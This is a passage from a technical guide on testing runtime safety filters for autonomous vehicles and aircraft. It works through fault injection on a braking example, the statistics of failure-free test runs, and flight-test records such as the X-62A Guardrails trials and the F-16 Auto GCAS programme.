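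Random sampling can also reveal weaknesses introduced by a design change. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compares centralized and decentralized filters for a group of spacecraft inspecting another one. A random search found failures of the decentralized filter but none of the centralized one. A filter that passes every test with one vehicle may therefore need retesting when a second vehicle with its own filter is added.

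### Searching for failures

Most random runs test situations the filter handles easily. A search method instead uses the result of each run to choose the next one. The lowest h in a run is a natural score. If a run of the braking vehicle ends with a lowest h of 0.5 m, the search can change the start speed, the delay or the braking slightly, keep whichever change lowers the score, and continue until h becomes negative or the budget runs out.

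*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists three families of search. Fuzzing changes the inputs at random and keeps promising variants. Reinforcement learning can train an adversary rewarded for causing failures, which is useful when nobody knows which sequence of commands is most harmful. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this.

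The same survey calls the balance between criticality and validity the central challenge, because an unrestricted search tends to find failures that can't happen. For example, no filter could prevent a collision with an obstacle that suddenly appears 1 m in front of a vehicle moving at 6 m/s. The tester has to restrict the search to the operating domain and then check by hand that each failure is physically plausible.

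A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the filter works, since the search may have got stuck among scenarios the filter handles easily. One way to check the search is to plant a known error in the filter, such as a stopping distance computed with half the allowance for speed error, and see whether the search finds it.

### Injecting faults into the braking filter

So far the simulated vehicle has matched the filter's assumptions, but fault injection deliberately violates them. In the following runs, the vehicle starts 8 m from the obstacle and coasts toward it at 6 m/s. The filter is set to stop it at the obstacle, without the 1 m margin, so that any error shows up as an overshoot. The overshoot is how far past the obstacle's position the vehicle would stop if nothing were there.

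At 6 m/s, a switching filter starts braking 3.6 m from the obstacle, the stopping distance at 5 m/s². If the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 36/8 = 4.5 m and overshoots by 0.9 m. If the brakes deliver the full 5 m/s² but the command takes effect 0.1 s late, the vehicle travels 0.6 m before braking and overshoots by that amount. With both faults, it needs 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1 m and overshoots by 1.5 m, hitting the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

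The CBF filter has no such simple formula because it adjusts the brakes continuously. With α(h) = 2h and a coasting vehicle, it commands braking of

5 − 10h/v

whenever this is positive, up to the maximum of 5 m/s². Each change in speed or distance changes the next command, so the motion has to be integrated numerically. The result also depends on what "weak brakes" means. The brakes may have a ceiling of 4 m/s² and follow gentler commands exactly, or they may deliver only 80% of every command. The switching filter gives the same result in both cases because it only ever commands full braking.

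| Fault | Switching filter | CBF filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops at the obstacle | Creeps up to the obstacle |
| Brakes reach at most 4 m/s² | Overshoots by 0.9 m | Creeps up to the obstacle |
| Brakes deliver 80% of each command | Overshoots by 0.9 m | Overshoots by about 0.2 m |
| 0.1 s delay | Overshoots by 0.6 m | Stops about 0.06 m short |
| At most 4 m/s² and 0.1 s delay | Overshoots by 1.5 m | Overshoots by about 0.03 m |
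| 80% of each command and 0.1 s delay | Overshoots by 1.5 m | Overshoots by about 0.4 m |

The CBF filter does better in every faulty run because it starts braking 3 m earlier and corrects for weak braking. If the vehicle slows less than expected, h falls faster and the filter commands harder braking at the next step. The 4 m/s² ceiling hardly matters because the filter commands at most about 4.02 m/s² in this run.

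The CBF filter compensates for weak brakes only if it starts braking early enough, which depends on α and the start state. With α(h) = 10h, the filter begins to brake 4.2 m from the obstacle. Even immediate braking at 4 m/s² would need 4.5 m, so the vehicle overshoots by at least 0.3 m. With α(h) = 2h, a run that begins at 6 m/s and 3.7 m from the obstacle overshoots by 0.8 m because of the weak brakes, even though the start state is inside the safe set as the filter computes it. The operating domain guarantees a view of 8 m, so this state shouldn't occur in normal service, but a test plan that only uses distant starts would never reveal the problem.

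The table also shows why faults need to be tested in pairs. With the 1 m margin restored, the switching filter tolerates either weak brakes or the delay, but not both together. Weak brakes alone would use up 0.9 m of that margin, which is also supposed to cover the sensor errors.

Steady and fluctuating sensor errors need separate tests. If the distance sensor always reads 0.2 m too long, the switching filter overshoots by 0.2 m. If the error fluctuates between −0.2 and +0.2 m, a single low reading is enough to trigger braking early, which is safe, but the next high reading may release the brakes. For the CBF filter, an error of 0.2 m changes the command by 2/v, which is 0.33 m/s² at 6 m/s and 2 m/s² at 1 m/s, so a noisy sensor makes the last metre of the stop the roughest.

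Disturbances can also affect the command itself. *CBF / ISSf-CBF Playground*, an interactive simulation, lets the user add noise to the control channel of a simple moving agent. When the noise is large, an ordinary CBF filter can let the agent hit an obstacle. A robust version prevents this by keeping the agent farther from obstacles, so the team has to decide how much room to give up.

When an input is lost, the result depends on when the fault occurs. If the switching filter waits 100 ms after the last distance reading before it brakes, a signal failure early in the approach makes the vehicle stop early. Only a failure in the last 100 ms before the border delays the braking. In the worst case, the signal fails right at the border and the vehicle brakes the full 0.6 m late. Cutting the signal at random moments will therefore mostly produce harmless runs.

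### Eleven filters on unsafe driving policies

Learned policies that still drive badly also make good stand-ins for the agent, because they fail less predictably than a script does. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses such policies to compare eleven filters in simulated traffic.

Xu and colleagues took ten driving policies from early in training, when the policies drove fast and collided often. Five had trained on a roundabout and five on an intersection without traffic lights, both modelled on real places in Aachen. Each policy then drove three one-minute runs on each map, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection, which gave 60 runs per filter. All filters used the same solver and emergency manoeuvre, and the researchers tuned each filter's settings.

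Five of the filters were one-step filters, which limit how much a safety margin may shrink in the next step. The other six were backup-based filters, which check whether the current action is acceptable by predicting what would happen if the vehicles braked to a standstill after it.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which safe braking was no longer guaranteed | Emergency fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps |
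|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 for each | not reported |
| Backup CBF from earlier work | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding, which switches to the backup | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |
| New filter with an equal split between vehicles | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
| New filter with simplified vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 |
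| New filter, computed centrally | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 |

Only the backup-based filters avoided all collisions. The one-step filters had to relax their constraints in 18% to 59% of steps, and all their collisions followed a step in which no permitted action satisfied the constraints.

For example, a car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, toward a stopped car, and the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20% in each 0.1 s step. The car covers 1.39 m per step, so the filter starts braking only when the gap is below 6.9 m. At 6 m/s², the maximum braking in this simulation, the car needs 16 m to stop, so it hits the stopped car. This is the same mistake as using the distance itself as h for the braking vehicle.

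Two of the variants help to rule out simplified vehicle shapes, which one-step filters often use, as the cause of the collisions. A one-step version of the new filter with exact shapes still collided 0.61 times per kilometre, while the backup-based version with simplified shapes didn't collide at all.

No collisions occurred with any of the six backup-based filters, so collision counts alone can't distinguish them. The earlier backup CBF lost its safety guarantee in 14 runs and avoided collisions in those runs only by luck. Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee but used emergency braking about twenty times as often as the new filter. The filters also kept traffic moving. The number of vehicles reaching their destinations rose from 0.87 to about 1.2 per second, partly because vehicles no longer crashed on the way.

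Xu and colleagues developed the filter that performed best, which is a reason for some caution. The main finding doesn't depend on their filter, though, because two earlier backup-based methods also avoided all collisions. A more serious limitation is that the simulator moves the vehicles with exactly the equations the filter predicts with, and the vehicles exchange their positions and routes without delay or loss. The comparison includes none of the faults from the braking example. It shows which filters work when their assumptions hold, and a laboratory test is still to come.

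### How many runs without a failure are enough

If a filter fails in a fraction p of critical events, it gets through n independent events without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of p or more with confidence C, a team needs enough runs to push this probability down to 1 − C:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3.00. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to the 299 events in the stage plan. With p = 0.001, the requirement rises to 2,995 events. The result is approximately 3/p, so reducing p tenfold requires about ten times as many events.

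Like the 3,000-hour gate for the agent, a test that allows no failures in 299 runs rejects a filter ten times better than required about one time in four. If the team decides before seeing any failures to accept one, it needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and a filter that good passes 92% of the time. If the team fixes the program after a failure, it has to restart the count with newly drawn events, because rerunning the old ones only shows that the fix works for them.

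The runs also have to be independent. A simulation without randomness gives the same result every time, so 299 repetitions from one start state count as one run. A team also cannot count time steps as separate runs, since 299 steps of 10 ms make up only three seconds of driving.

By this formula, 60 one-minute runs without a collision in the traffic comparison would rule out a collision rate above about 4.9% of runs. That bound is optimistic because the runs share ten policies and two maps. The strongest evidence for the new filter's safety is its proof, and the runs mainly show that the program matches the proof.

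### Why provoked failures do not give a rate

The formula estimates a rate in operation only if the simulation samples events in the same proportions as they occur in operation. Runs chosen to provoke failure don't meet this condition, so one failure in 10,000 such runs doesn't mean that the filter fails once in 10,000 events in operation. The search may have spent most of its runs on conditions that the vehicle meets once a year, or it may have missed a more common failure. The 98.32% in the satellite test is likewise a share of the sampled start states. It would be the success rate in orbit only if the satellite entered those states as often as the test sampled them.

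Importance sampling can turn provoked failures into a failure rate, but it requires knowing how common each condition is in operation. Suppose 1% of real approaches happen on a wet road, while half of 1,000 simulated runs do. The filter fails in 50 of the 500 wet runs and in none of the dry ones, so the raw failure rate is 5%. Because the filter fails in 10% of wet runs and only 1% of real approaches are wet, the estimated failure rate in operation is 0.1%. If wet roads are five times as common as assumed, the estimate rises to 0.5%, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the error.

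A team therefore needs two separate sets of runs, one provoked and one randomly drawn. It uses the provoked runs to find errors and reports each failure with its cause and the lowest value of h. It bases the statistical claim only on the randomly drawn runs and leaves the provoked ones out of the count, even if they all passed.

### Whether the simulator resembles the plant

These numbers apply only to the simulated vehicle. If the simulated brakes decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s² and the real ones at 4, then 2,995 perfect runs don't measure the real stopping distance. More runs reduce the statistical error but not the error from the wrong braking value.

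Simulation is most likely to miss a filter's errors when the filter and simulator share a model, as they did in the traffic comparison, because any mistake in the shared equations affects both in the same way. For example, if both compute stopping distance from the same wrong brake data, the simulated vehicle will stop exactly where the filter predicted. It helps if different people write the simulator, using their own measurements of the vehicle.

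The simulator's step size can distort the result. Many simulators, including the one in the traffic comparison, use the explicit Euler method, which moves the vehicle through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step. With steps of 0.1 s, a vehicle braking from 6 m/s at 5 m/s² covers 3.9 m instead of 3.6 m, so a correct switching filter would appear to overshoot by 0.3 m. With steps of 10 ms, the error shrinks to 3 cm. When the vehicle accelerates, the simulated distance is too short, so a coarse step can also hide a real problem. Repeating some runs with a step ten times smaller is a simple way to check for these errors.

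Other gaps are harder to close without physical tests. Hess and colleagues mention disturbances that change over time and objects that temporarily block a sensor's view. A simulator includes such effects only if someone thought of them and knew roughly how large they are. Before leaving this stage, the team should therefore list the assumed values in the simulator that nobody has measured yet. For the braking vehicle, the brakes' response time should be near the top of the list, since the slow brakes in the V-model example used up more than the whole margin.

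## Testing on hardware: two aircraft safety systems

Engineers can measure the filter's share of that response time before any vehicle moves. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the computer that will be installed in the vehicle runs the filter's final program. A simulator sends sensor signals to the computer through its real connectors, reads the braking commands it returns, and moves the simulated vehicle accordingly.

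### What the real computer adds

A simulation on a workstation usually waits for the filter to finish its calculation before it moves the vehicle. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulated vehicle keeps moving in real time, so it travels farther before braking if a cycle is slow. The braking filter has 50 ms from sensor reading to braking. In a hypothetical case, a reading waits up to 10 ms for the next control cycle, the calculation takes 5 ms, and the command waits up to 10 ms for its turn on the vehicle's data network. That leaves 25 ms for the brakes. The tester records the slowest cycle while the computer carries the heaviest load it will have in service. If the agent runs on the same processor, the tester must also run the agent's program, or a dummy program that uses as much memory and processor time.

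Timing is harder to test when the filter contains a solver. A solver iterates until its answer is accurate enough, so the number of iterations can change with the state, and the test may miss the slowest state. An explicit filter replaces the solver with a fixed formula. For the braking vehicle, the program takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and −b + 2bh/v, then clips the result to what the brakes can deliver. A separate rule handles standstill, where the formula would divide by zero. The program does nearly the same few operations in every state, so even a short test comes close to measuring the worst-case running time.

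This matters most on small computers with short cycles, such as the 150-microsecond cycle of the electric drive mentioned earlier. The aircraft filter by Mousavi and colleagues is explicit in this sense.

The final computer may also handle numbers differently. Suppose it stores speed in millimetres per second as a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. A speed of 6 m/s is stored as 6,000, but its square is 36 million, which is too large to store, so the calculated stopping distance is wrong. A workstation uses larger integers by default, so the error would not appear in tests there.

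Sensor faults are more realistic on the bench too. In a pure simulation, a tester marks a reading as missing, and it stays missing. A loose plug on real hardware produces bursts of good and bad readings, and a filter that restarts its 100 ms timeout after every good reading may never reach its fallback. On the bench, the tester can unplug the sensor, delay its messages or repeat an old one, and measure how long the filter takes to respond.

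None of this shows how the brakes behave, because the vehicle is still simulated. Finding out requires moving the real machine toward a limit, which two aircraft programmes have done in unusual detail.

### A backup turn for a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report flight tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. To their knowledge, no one had flown a CBF-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

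The filter's backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence (the border of a forbidden area) and holds its altitude, so it respects both a floor and a ceiling. Using one manoeuvre to satisfy several limits avoids the conflicts between constraints that can leave a solver without a solution.

To hold its altitude in a turn with bank angle φ, the aircraft needs lift equal to 1/cos φ times its weight. The radius of the turn is V²/(g·tan φ), where V is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the load is 2 g and the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at the fence therefore needs at least 2.4 km to turn away before crossing it, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At 75 degrees the radius shrinks to 1.1 km, but the load rises to almost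 3.9 g.

No one has to write the safe set down as a formula. At each step, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre over a fixed horizon T and computes

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the state that the aircraft reaches θ seconds after starting the manoeuvre in state x. The function h measures the distance to the nearest limit, and h_b is non-negative on the backup safe set, a small set of states in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. If h_I is non-negative, the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in the backup safe set. The states where h_I is non-negative form a larger safe set, and Singletary and colleagues cite a theorem that the backup controller keeps the aircraft inside it.

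For the braking vehicle, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup safe set contains the states in which the vehicle is stationary before the obstacle. If the vehicle starts 8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, the smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 4.4 m, which matches the value given by the formula for h.

### Blending

An ordinary CBF filter would now need the gradient of h_I, which is expensive for an aircraft model with eight state variables. Guardrails avoids the gradient, and the optimisation problem with it, by mixing two commands:

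u = (1 − λ)·u_nom + λ·u_b, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I})

The pilot's command is u_nom, the backup command is u_b, and β is a positive constant. When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the border of the safe set, λ is one and only the backup command is applied, so the set stays forward invariant whatever the pilot does.

β determines how early the pilot notices the filter. When the filter is applied to the braking vehicle with a controller that coasts and β = 1 per metre, it brakes at 0.06 m/s² when h is 4.4 m, at 1.8 m/s² when h is 1 m, and at up to 4.9 m/s² just before the vehicle stops, 3 cm short of the obstacle. With β = 0.5, it starts at 0.55 m/s², peaks at 4.3 m/s² and stops the vehicle 32 cm short. A smaller β gives a gentler stop and a larger margin, but it also changes commands that were safe. By the strict count used for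 the braking filter, blending always intervenes because λ never quite reaches zero, so a team testing such a filter has to decide how large a change counts as an intervention.

Blending had already worked on small drones. In outdoor trials, a pilot flew a quadrotor towards a virtual wall at more than 100 km/h, and the filter stopped it before it crossed. The backup manoeuvre was to brake to a hover some distance short of the wall. Moving from the drone to the jet changed the manoeuvre, the model and the possible harm, but not the structure of the filter.

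### From one limit to several

The VISTA flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues describe the tests in order of increasing difficulty, starting with a limit on the load factor (the number of g the pilot feels).

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The filter's command stayed within the limits; the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
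| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll toward it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; the pilot then took over and ended the run |
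| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, once for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and the floor; the load again went slightly over |

This order makes failures easier to diagnose. The load limit needs no backup manoeuvre, since the filter clips the command to the permitted range. A failure in that test would have pointed to the connection between filter and aircraft. The altitude test adds a simulated backup manoeuvre that uses one command, and the geofence test requires two at once, roll rate and load factor.

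In every test, a human pilot supplied the unsafe commands. VISTA can fly under the control of an AI agent, but none took part. A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in, because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on where commands come from and a pilot, unlike a script, can adapt to what the filter does. But a badly trained agent might reverse its commands fifty times a second, which no pilot does, and the flights didn't test that case. Blending passes on part of such a command until λ reaches one, so the aircraft could shake even where it is safe.

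### Fourteen successes

Singletary and colleagues report 14 test points over five flights, with a 100% success rate. If the test points are treated as independent trials, the formula for failure-free runs excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 19%. A filter that failed one time in ten would still have a 23% chance of passing all 14 trials. The assumption of independence is rough. The tests shared one aircraft and one test area, which makes them less informative than 14 unrelated trials, but some test points included several attempts to breach a limit. The results are good evidence that the filter can work on a real jet, with real delays and aerodynamics, but they give little information about how often it would fail.

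The count also depends on the definition of success. The measured load factor exceeded 4 g, and the runs in which this happened would have failed a criterion that allowed no violations but passed one that tolerated a few tenths of a g. Either criterion is defensible, since the 4 g limit was for the pilot's comfort and safety, and an F-16 can withstand 4.2 g. The choice is much easier to defend if the team wrote it down before the flight.

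The overshoot occurs because the design model simplifies the aircraft's response to a load command, treating it as a simple lag that approaches its target without ever passing it. Clipping the command is enough to keep the load within limits in that model, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and overshoots. Singletary and colleagues suggest clipping the command a little below the limit, or treating the load as a state of the aircraft with a better model of the response. Clipping below the limit is simpler and adds a safety margin, like the braking filter's 1 m, but the size of that margin has to come from a measurement like this one.

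The blending caused the bobbing near the altitude limits. As the pilot pushed toward the floor, λ rose and the backup command lifted the nose. The aircraft then moved away from the floor, λ fell, and the pilot's command took over again. Giving the backup controller more authority near the limit would reduce the motion, but the team decided against this because it wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also became active relatively far from the floor, so the pilot had less airspace to fly in without intervention than necessary.

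In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, a problem that no limit covered. This posed little danger to a fighter with an alert pilot and four miles of air below it. The design model leaves out the equation for airspeed because the filter doesn't control airspeed. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the terms of ISO 21448, the tests seem to have moved a hazardous scenario from unknown to known.

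Singletary is also co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns research on CBFs into safety products. The article reports the overshoots and the bobbing, which makes it more credible, but independent flight tests would be stronger evidence.

### Do no harm first

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is a much older programme than Guardrails and has the numbers that Guardrails lacks. It takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such crashes happen when the pilot of a working aircraft is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), they account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

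Auto GCAS is a switching filter. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, modelling a delay phase, a manoeuvre phase and a straight climb. It then takes the terrain heights around that path from a digital map and builds a profile from the highest point at each distance. If the predicted path comes too close to this profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It intervenes at the last possible moment and then gives control back.

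Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out three design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system manoeuvres only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Collision avoidance ranks last among the criteria because a system that fails to act leaves the pilot no worse off than having no system, whereas a pull-up into another aircraft is an accident that the system caused. The second criterion protects the third, because a system can't prevent collisions if the pilot has switched it off. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found pilots ignoring ground warnings, or switching the warning system off, because of frequent false alarms.

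Ranking the requirements settles design questions that a list of equal requirements leaves open. For example, if the aircraft's position is doubtful, a system that put avoiding collisions first would pull up to be safe. Under Skoog's order it should not intervene, so an integrity check has to approve each recovery. The braking filter's criteria instead require full braking when a sensor fails. A vehicle stopped on an empty road is usually safe, but an aircraft has no equivalent state. The braking filter's rule is worth reconsidering for cases where a car follows close behind.

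### Approaching the ground in steps

By 2009, the technology had been developed for 22 years on an experimental F-16. It had performed more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight, and over 40 evaluation pilots had flown with it. In 1995 it saved the test aircraft. The campaign Skoog describes was meant to bring this research into production aircraft.

Its test plan began with the unmodified aircraft and the new instruments, then added the autopilot changes and the collision avoidance functions. Each time the team changed the avionics, it rechecked the F-16's existing systems. The team flew high runs before low ones, over both smooth ground and mountains. It used separate runs to measure nuisance, the aviation term for unneeded interventions, first on set profiles and later in flying that resembled real missions. One objective was to measure how much the navigation, the terrain map and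 the autopilot each contributed to the total error. A team that knows only the total can't tell which part to improve if the error exceeds the safety margin.

The team measured the safety of each run by its available reaction time, which is the time between the start of the system's recovery and the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. Skoog argues that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for dive angle, speed and the aircraft's performance. At 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 150 m of height in 1.5 seconds in a 30-degree dive, but only about 55 m in a 10-degree dive. A fixed margin of 100 m would therefore be generous in the shallow dive and too small in the steep one. The braking filter uses the same quantity to limit unneeded braking, since it may act at most 1 second before the last moment.

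The team flew every run in the simulator first. The first real flights left at least 4 seconds of reaction time. For runs that imitated particular accidents, the team reduced this to 3 seconds, then 2, then 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew was no longer comfortable. During each run, a control room monitored altitude, dive angle, bank, speed and system status. If it called an abort before the automatic recovery had begun, the pilot activated a separate recovery function with the gun trigger and then flew out by hand. The team had therefore planned what to do if the filter failed and how much time that would take. Tests that drive a vehicle at a foam obstacle need fewer precautions, but testers can follow the same sequence by first placing the virtual obstacle well in front of the real one, then moving it closer to the real one with each run.

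The campaign ended in 2010 with its 103rd flight. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports over 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. A later Air Force article puts the number of recoveries at 1,670, with no failures. If the recoveries are treated as independent trials, 1,670 successes exclude failure rates above about 0.18%, roughly a hundredth of the bound for Guardrails. This bound is optimistic for use in service, because the team chose the dives and flew some of them at the same peak. Auto GCAS collected about 16 recoveries per flight, while Guardrails collected about three test points per flight. At that rate, Guardrails would need over 100 flights to reach the 299 successes that support a failure rate below 1%.

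The last flight ran from Edwards to Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. It tested whether the system avoided nuisance activations at low level and whether it recovered the aircraft from typical accident profiles. A Lockheed engineer on board recalled dirt blowing up from the desert floor and no nuisance activations. He had worked on the design since 1989, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, flying that low is the right test, because a system that stays silent at 10,000 ft may still activate needlessly near the ground.

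Long validation also delays the protection a system can provide. Skoog counts seven accidents since the project began, with five deaths in total, that the system could have prevented.

### The record in service

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its newer F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two pilots within four months. By 2016 it was on more than 600 aircraft. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, which is close to an ideal case for a filter because the unconscious pilot couldn't have reacted to any warning. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Hook and colleagues, citing a 2021 source, report that no aircraft with the system had had an accident of the kind it is meant to prevent.

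These saves are stronger evidence than any test, because neither the pilots nor the situations were chosen to test the system. But they don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often the system should have acted, and nobody records the dives from which pilots recovered in time on their own. A list of saves also leaves out the number of unneeded pull-ups.

Even counting saves requires judgement, since someone has to decide what would have happened without the system. The F-22 has its own version of the system, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves between 2016 and 2021, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only one. A team that plans to count saves should log enough data to simulate each incident without the filter.

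Testing also continued after release. About two years after the first installations, the test squadron was still trying out fixes to problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) described the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

### The same idea in a small aeroplane

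Small private aircraft hit the ground far more often than fighters do, so there is a good case for protecting them the same way. NASA has built a ground collision avoidance module that they can carry, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid the University of Tulsa to evaluate it. Hook and colleagues tuned the module, whose software is related to the F-16's, for the Cessna 172, a common single-engine aeroplane. A Cessna is slow enough to turn away from a mountain, so the module checks three escape manoeuvres: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It intervenes only when just one of them would still avoid the ground.

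To measure protection, they ran 64,493 simulated flights over southern California in which an autopilot was set to fly the aeroplane toward the ground. The module activated in 49,804 of them, and the aeroplane still hit the ground in 771 of those, a protection rate of 98.45%. The failures clustered in the mountains and at speeds close to the stall, where a Cessna has little power left to climb. Left turns had the lowest protection rate, 96.61%, probably because the module's model of that turn matches the simulated aeroplane less closely.

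The researchers also discarded one run in which the module stayed inactive and the aeroplane crashed, because the run had begun very close to the ground. This is understandable, since they had decided to exclude starts that were already hopeless. But the reported rate of missed activations is 0.00% only because they excluded this run, so an independent reviewer would want to see it.

To test for nuisance, Hook and colleagues used recorded flights instead. Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed about once a second, and ground stations record the messages. The team took the recordings of Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport near Los Angeles from January to April 2021. They removed incomplete messages, started a new flight segment wherever more than 30 seconds were missing, and filled in values between the one-second readings. The module also needs bank angle and climb angle, which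 the broadcasts lack, so they computed these from the shape of the path. Then they fed the module the data for each moment and noted whether it would have taken over.

The result covers 8,241 flight segments totalling 3,377 hours. The module would have activated at least once in 34.05% of the segments, although none of these flights ended in a collision. It would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour. The share of segments is more reliable than the number of activations, because the aeroplane would have climbed away after a real activation and the rest of the recording would no longer match its flight path.

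Most of the activations happened close to runways. A landing is hard to tell from an accident by height, speed and descent alone, so the module ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%. But many pilots practise touch-and-go landings, in which the aeroplane touches the runway and takes off again. On the way in, they fly low just outside the rectangle. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the airport instead. That would also remove protection from anyone about to crash there, so it needs its own test.

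Some activations were correct responses to practice emergency landings away from any runway, and fewer than 1% of runs contained altitude readings that suddenly dropped to almost zero. The method may also have produced false alarms because it treats ground speed as airspeed. An aeroplane landing at an airspeed of 65 knots into a 15-knot headwind is treated as flying at 50 knots, which makes its ability to climb seem much lower than it is. The 34% figure is therefore best read as a warning sign, and measuring the exact nuisance rate would require flights with the module on board.

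*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports 53 flights by another FAA-sponsored team, which connected a different version of NASA's module to a commercially available autopilot. The flights totaled 61.3 hours, including low flying and airport traffic, and produced few nuisance activations. At the rate from the recordings, there would have been about 120. The version, the tuning and the way the pilots flew could each explain part of the difference, and 61 hours is a small sample, but the result suggests that the problem lies in the settings rather than the idea.

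The version in the recordings did well at preventing collisions, which is third in the F-16's priority order, but poorly at leaving the pilot alone, which is second. Hook and colleagues add that an unexpected pull-up during take-off or landing could itself endanger the aeroplane, which bears on the first priority. The simulated rescues show the same imbalance. Most cleared the ground by more than the 50 ft the module aims for, so it could have waited longer before intervening.

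No one could have predicted this from the F-16's record. Its pilots fly low on purpose, over open terrain, and the designers spent years preventing false alarms there. Private pilots fly low mainly around airports, so a flight through a mountain canyon without a false alarm doesn't show how the system will behave during landing practice at Van Nuys. A team that moves a filter to a new operating domain can reuse the architecture, the test methods and perhaps the proof, but it has to measure unneeded interventions again. Recordings of ordinary operation are an easy way to start, because they need no filter on board and put nobody at risk.

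## Connecting the filter to the agent

In the tests so far, the proposed actions came from scripts, recordings, half-trained policies or human pilots. The agent that the filter will supervise adds its own computing load, drives in its own way and sometimes runs other protective software. Any of these can cause a filter to fail even if it passed every test without the agent.

### Assumptions that stop holding

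The braking filter assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Suppose the team measured this on an empty vehicle, but the agent will use the vehicle to carry goods. If the brakes produce a fixed force, a load that adds 20% to the vehicle's mass cuts the deceleration to about 4.2 m/s² and lengthens the stopping distance from 6 m/s by 0.7 m. Sensor errors and the response time can take up 0.8 m of the 1 m margin, so the loaded vehicle can hit the obstacle.

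An assumption can also fail long after installation. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a workshop presentation at MIT, applies the same kind of hazard analysis as the wingman flight test to robots that carry goods among people in a warehouse. In one scenario, a system designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 ms. At its top speed of 2 m/s, a robot travels about 4 cm during the shorter delay and 36 cm during the longer one. In another scenario, the warehouse lighting slowly turns bluer, and the accuracy of the robots' perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. Both systems would have passed a check on the day of installation, so the team has to repeat such checks during operation.

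### Delays that add up

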